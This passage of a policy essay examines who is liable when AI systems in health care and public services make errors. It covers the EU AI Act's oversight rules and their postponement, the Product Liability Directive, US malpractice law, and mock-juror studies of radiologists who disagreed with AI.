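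In American health insurance, a doctor's signature may not mean that the doctor reviewed the claim. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the insurer's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer had flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, a named doctor signed each refusal without really reviewing the claim.

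Green's critique is therefore strongest against the idea that a signature makes a decision safer. It is weaker against naming a person whom those affected can contact and who has the power to reverse the decision. A law could require both such a person and separate proof that errors get caught.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act comes close to Green's target in places, but it puts the main duty on the maker. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output, and can stop it safely. The maker must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

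For everything else, the article does not require a person to approve each result. A service could comply with people on the loop, which is why Vara can present its monitoring system as human oversight. The article also does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could comply with tired or rushed overseers if they had the right training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the maker's instructions. That could protect a careful overseer, but it also gives the maker a reason to write long instructions that few people can follow all day.

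None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the act lists, such as hiring, public benefits and asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

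Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that sells one unit in 2027 can keep selling identical units to new customers in 2030. This gives makers a reason to put off major improvements to old designs. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this deadline may cover much of public health care.

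The duties for medical devices could shrink further before they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and the AI Act's requirements for those products, including human oversight, may then be limited. Germany's TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of the medical device rules, now under way, could stop the act from applying directly to medical devices. The association represents companies that test and certify products, so it has a commercial interest in stricter rules. But the warning is plausible, because the EU has just made a similar change for machinery.

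### Can exempt steps add up to an unregulated decision?

The exemption for small steps in Article 6(3) applies only to uses that the act lists, and does not cover AI in medical devices. It covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, and tools that improve work a person has already finished or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Systems that profile people never qualify.

The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret these conditions strictly. For example, software that sorts the papers in a visa file into fixed folders keeps the exemption, but it loses the exemption if it labels some of them "less useful". Showing an official the relevant law counts as preparation, but recommending an outcome does not.

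A benefits office might buy four tools from four companies. The first files the documents, the second sends back incomplete forms, the third finds the relevant rules and the fourth tidies the wording of the official's decision. Each could be exempt on its own, and a person decides every case. If each tool mishandled one application in 200, independently of the others and without the official noticing, about 2% of applications would be affected, or roughly 990 in 50,000, and the official would have signed the decisions on all of them.

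The Commission's draft tries to close this gap by allowing linked systems to count as one, including AI agents that coordinate their actions. But procedural or preparatory functions keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into the examination of an individual case. Each of the four companies could argue that its product is separable, and the office could argue that it only used each tool as sold.

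Each maker also judges whether its own system qualifies. It must write down its reasons, give them to authorities on request, and register the system in a public database. Authorities can order changes and impose penalties if a company has misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the July regulation removed the summary of the company's reasons from the public entry, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a weak claim. No one has to register the combination of four tools unless someone decides it is a system.

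*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a position paper from the software trade association BSA, argues that the draft guidelines would hold makers of low-risk components responsible for what other companies build with them. BSA points to Article 25 of the act, under which a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. Regulators and users would then have one identifiable company to deal with.

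As BSA points out, a company that makes a document sorter cannot control what a benefits office does with it. But the company that builds the sorter into a workflow may not know how it fails. The European Union's July regulation partly deals with this by requiring the original maker to provide documentation, known limitations and technical access to a company that takes over its duties. The requirement does not apply if the original maker has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. If contracts routinely include that restriction, the company that builds the workflow will be responsible for a component it cannot properly examine.

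So exempt steps can add up to a decision that the act's high-risk rules do not effectively govern, at least when the steps come from different suppliers. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes them as a draft awaiting adoption, and the Commission acknowledges that even the final version will not bind the courts.

Data protection law already covers part of the gap. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a supplier cannot escape the rules on automated decisions just because another firm takes the final step. The ruling helps less with the four tools in the benefits office, because none of them produces a score for the official to follow.

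### What changes for defective products in Europe

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate people who are harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets them claim compensation. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

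Those facts are hard to prove about software, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, and the court can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

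Because of these presumptions, the delay to the AI Act also affects compensation. Until August 2028, a patient cannot use a breach of the act's rules for medical AI to show that a device was defective. Breaches of the existing medical device rules would still count.

The directive deals with chains of suppliers better than the AI Act does. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component built into it under the first maker's control. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market takes on the maker's liability. Makers also remain liable for defects from software updates they control. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

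If defective software misses a tumour and a radiologist then misses it too, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce this liability to the patient. The maker might still owe less if the patient was partly at fault. This makes it harder to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone, at least where the patient can show that the software was defective. A 13% miss rate that the maker has measured and disclosed may not be a defect, because even a good test misses some cases.

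The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the people wrongly refused benefits in the earlier example could not use it. The Commission had proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Malpractice and product claims in the United States

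An American patient who sues a doctor must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, what a reasonable specialist would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to different combinations of AI advice, doctor's decision and outcome. A doctor who provides standard care is generally not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. A doctor who follows the AI away from standard care and harms the patient may be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of AI's potential benefit. This could change once using AI becomes part of the standard of care.

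Suing the maker is difficult for other reasons. Makers of medical products usually have to warn only the doctor, who is expected to pass on what matters to the patient. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that a tool for assessing whether defendants could safely be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The claimant's son had been killed, allegedly by a man released after such an assessment.

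Liability also depends on how a device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. In an earlier case, it had let most claims proceed when a device was cleared because it resembled an existing one, which is the usual route for radiology AI. A company that submits to the stricter review may therefore gain some protection from lawsuits.

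Few cases have tested these rules. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched court records and found 51 cases in which software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury (*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2024). Most did not involve modern AI.

Both kinds of claim depend on a doctor, and autonomous systems remove that doctor. If IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, no clinician has misread the image, and the maker had no clinician to warn. The patient could still sue the clinic for using the system on someone outside its approved group, or for ignoring symptoms. Otherwise, the patient would most naturally sue the maker.

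### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Because so few cases reach court, researchers have asked the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults short accounts of a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had followed AI advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. Rejecting AI advice to give an unusual dose did not protect doctors in the same way.

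In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 people to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist over either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. Some learned that AI had also missed the problem, some that AI had found it, and some that the radiologist had not used AI.

| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
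|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse. The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the differences from the group without AI were small enough to be due to chance. In the brain bleed case, fewer people sided with the patient once they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

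The mock jurors read a summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. The direction of the result still creates a problem for human checks on AI. Suppose that 95 of every 100 marks AI makes on screening images are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times, but only the other five patients have a reason to sue. A cautious radiologist would therefore accept too many alarms, which would send healthy women for more tests and make the human check less useful. Telling jurors the false alarm rate would reduce this pressure, so hospitals should record their own rates.

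### Which makers accept liability?

AI makers have accepted liability mainly where the system does a narrow job and no person checks the output. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, accepts liability and carries malpractice insurance to cover it. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, has also taken out malpractice insurance for its AI. In 2019, the American Medical Association called on developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses.

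Volvo's chief executive made a similar promise in 2015, saying the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving autonomously. Mercedes-Benz has accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot, which drove the car in slow motorway traffic while the driver looked away, on the condition that the driver took over when asked. That condition leaves room for a dispute about who was in control in the last few seconds before a crash.

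Makers of general-purpose AI, by contrast, have limited their liability. In its December 2024 consumer terms for users outside Europe, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy and generally capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater.

The contrast makes commercial sense because an insurer can estimate the cost of a narrow system's errors. Of the 819 people with usable results in the IDx-DR trial, the software cleared 25 who had the disease, or about 30 per 1,000. If one in 1,000 of those misses led to a $500,000 payment, the expected cost would be about $15 a test. I made up the payment and the one-in-1,000 rate, but an insurer could find real figures from experience. Nobody can do the same calculation for a chatbot that one customer uses for recipes and another for drug doses.

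A maker's acceptance of liability is also some evidence that it trusts its own figures. It doesn't prove the system is safe, since the company may expect few patients to find out about an error or sue. Accepting liability has little value if the company cannot pay, so a buyer should ask for proof of insurance.

### By step, by workflow or by who can change the system

The simplest way to divide responsibility is by step, with each company or professional answering for their own part. This matches how the FDA clears radiology software, function by function, and it rewards makers for building reliable components. But this approach works badly for errors that arise between steps. If a retrieval tool sends an image in a format that the next tool misreads, each company may be able to show that its product worked as described, and the patient must work out which to sue.

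Responsibility by workflow gives the patient one defendant, normally the hospital or firm that delivered the result. That organisation chose the tools and decided where to put checks, and it can recover money from suppliers through its contracts. However, a small clinic cannot inspect a model or bargain with a large supplier. It might avoid useful AI, or protect itself by making a radiologist sign everything, which would recreate the crumple zone.

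The remaining proposal is to hold responsible whoever can change the system, because they can prevent the next error. Article 25 of the AI Act and the product directive's rule on modified products both partly do this. In screening, the maker would answer for a faulty update, the hospital for raising the share of images that the software clears, and the firm that assembled the workflow for removing a check between steps. A radiologist who can change none of these would answer only for careless reading. Proving who changed what would be difficult, because it requires a record of every software version, setting and check at the time of the error. A hospital that cannot produce this record should not be able to shift the blame to the person who signed.

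British law on self-driving cars combines the last two approaches. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a car that was driving itself, then can recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim can be paid without first finding out whether a sensor, an update or a map caused the crash. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answer for how the car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

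Health services could copy the order of payment used for cars. The hospital or its insurer would compensate the patient, then use the record of changes to recover the cost from the maker or assembler. This would be harder than with cars, because a crash is obvious, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for years and might have been missed by a careful radiologist too. To decide which missed cancers count as errors, the hospital would need to know how often human readers miss the same kind.
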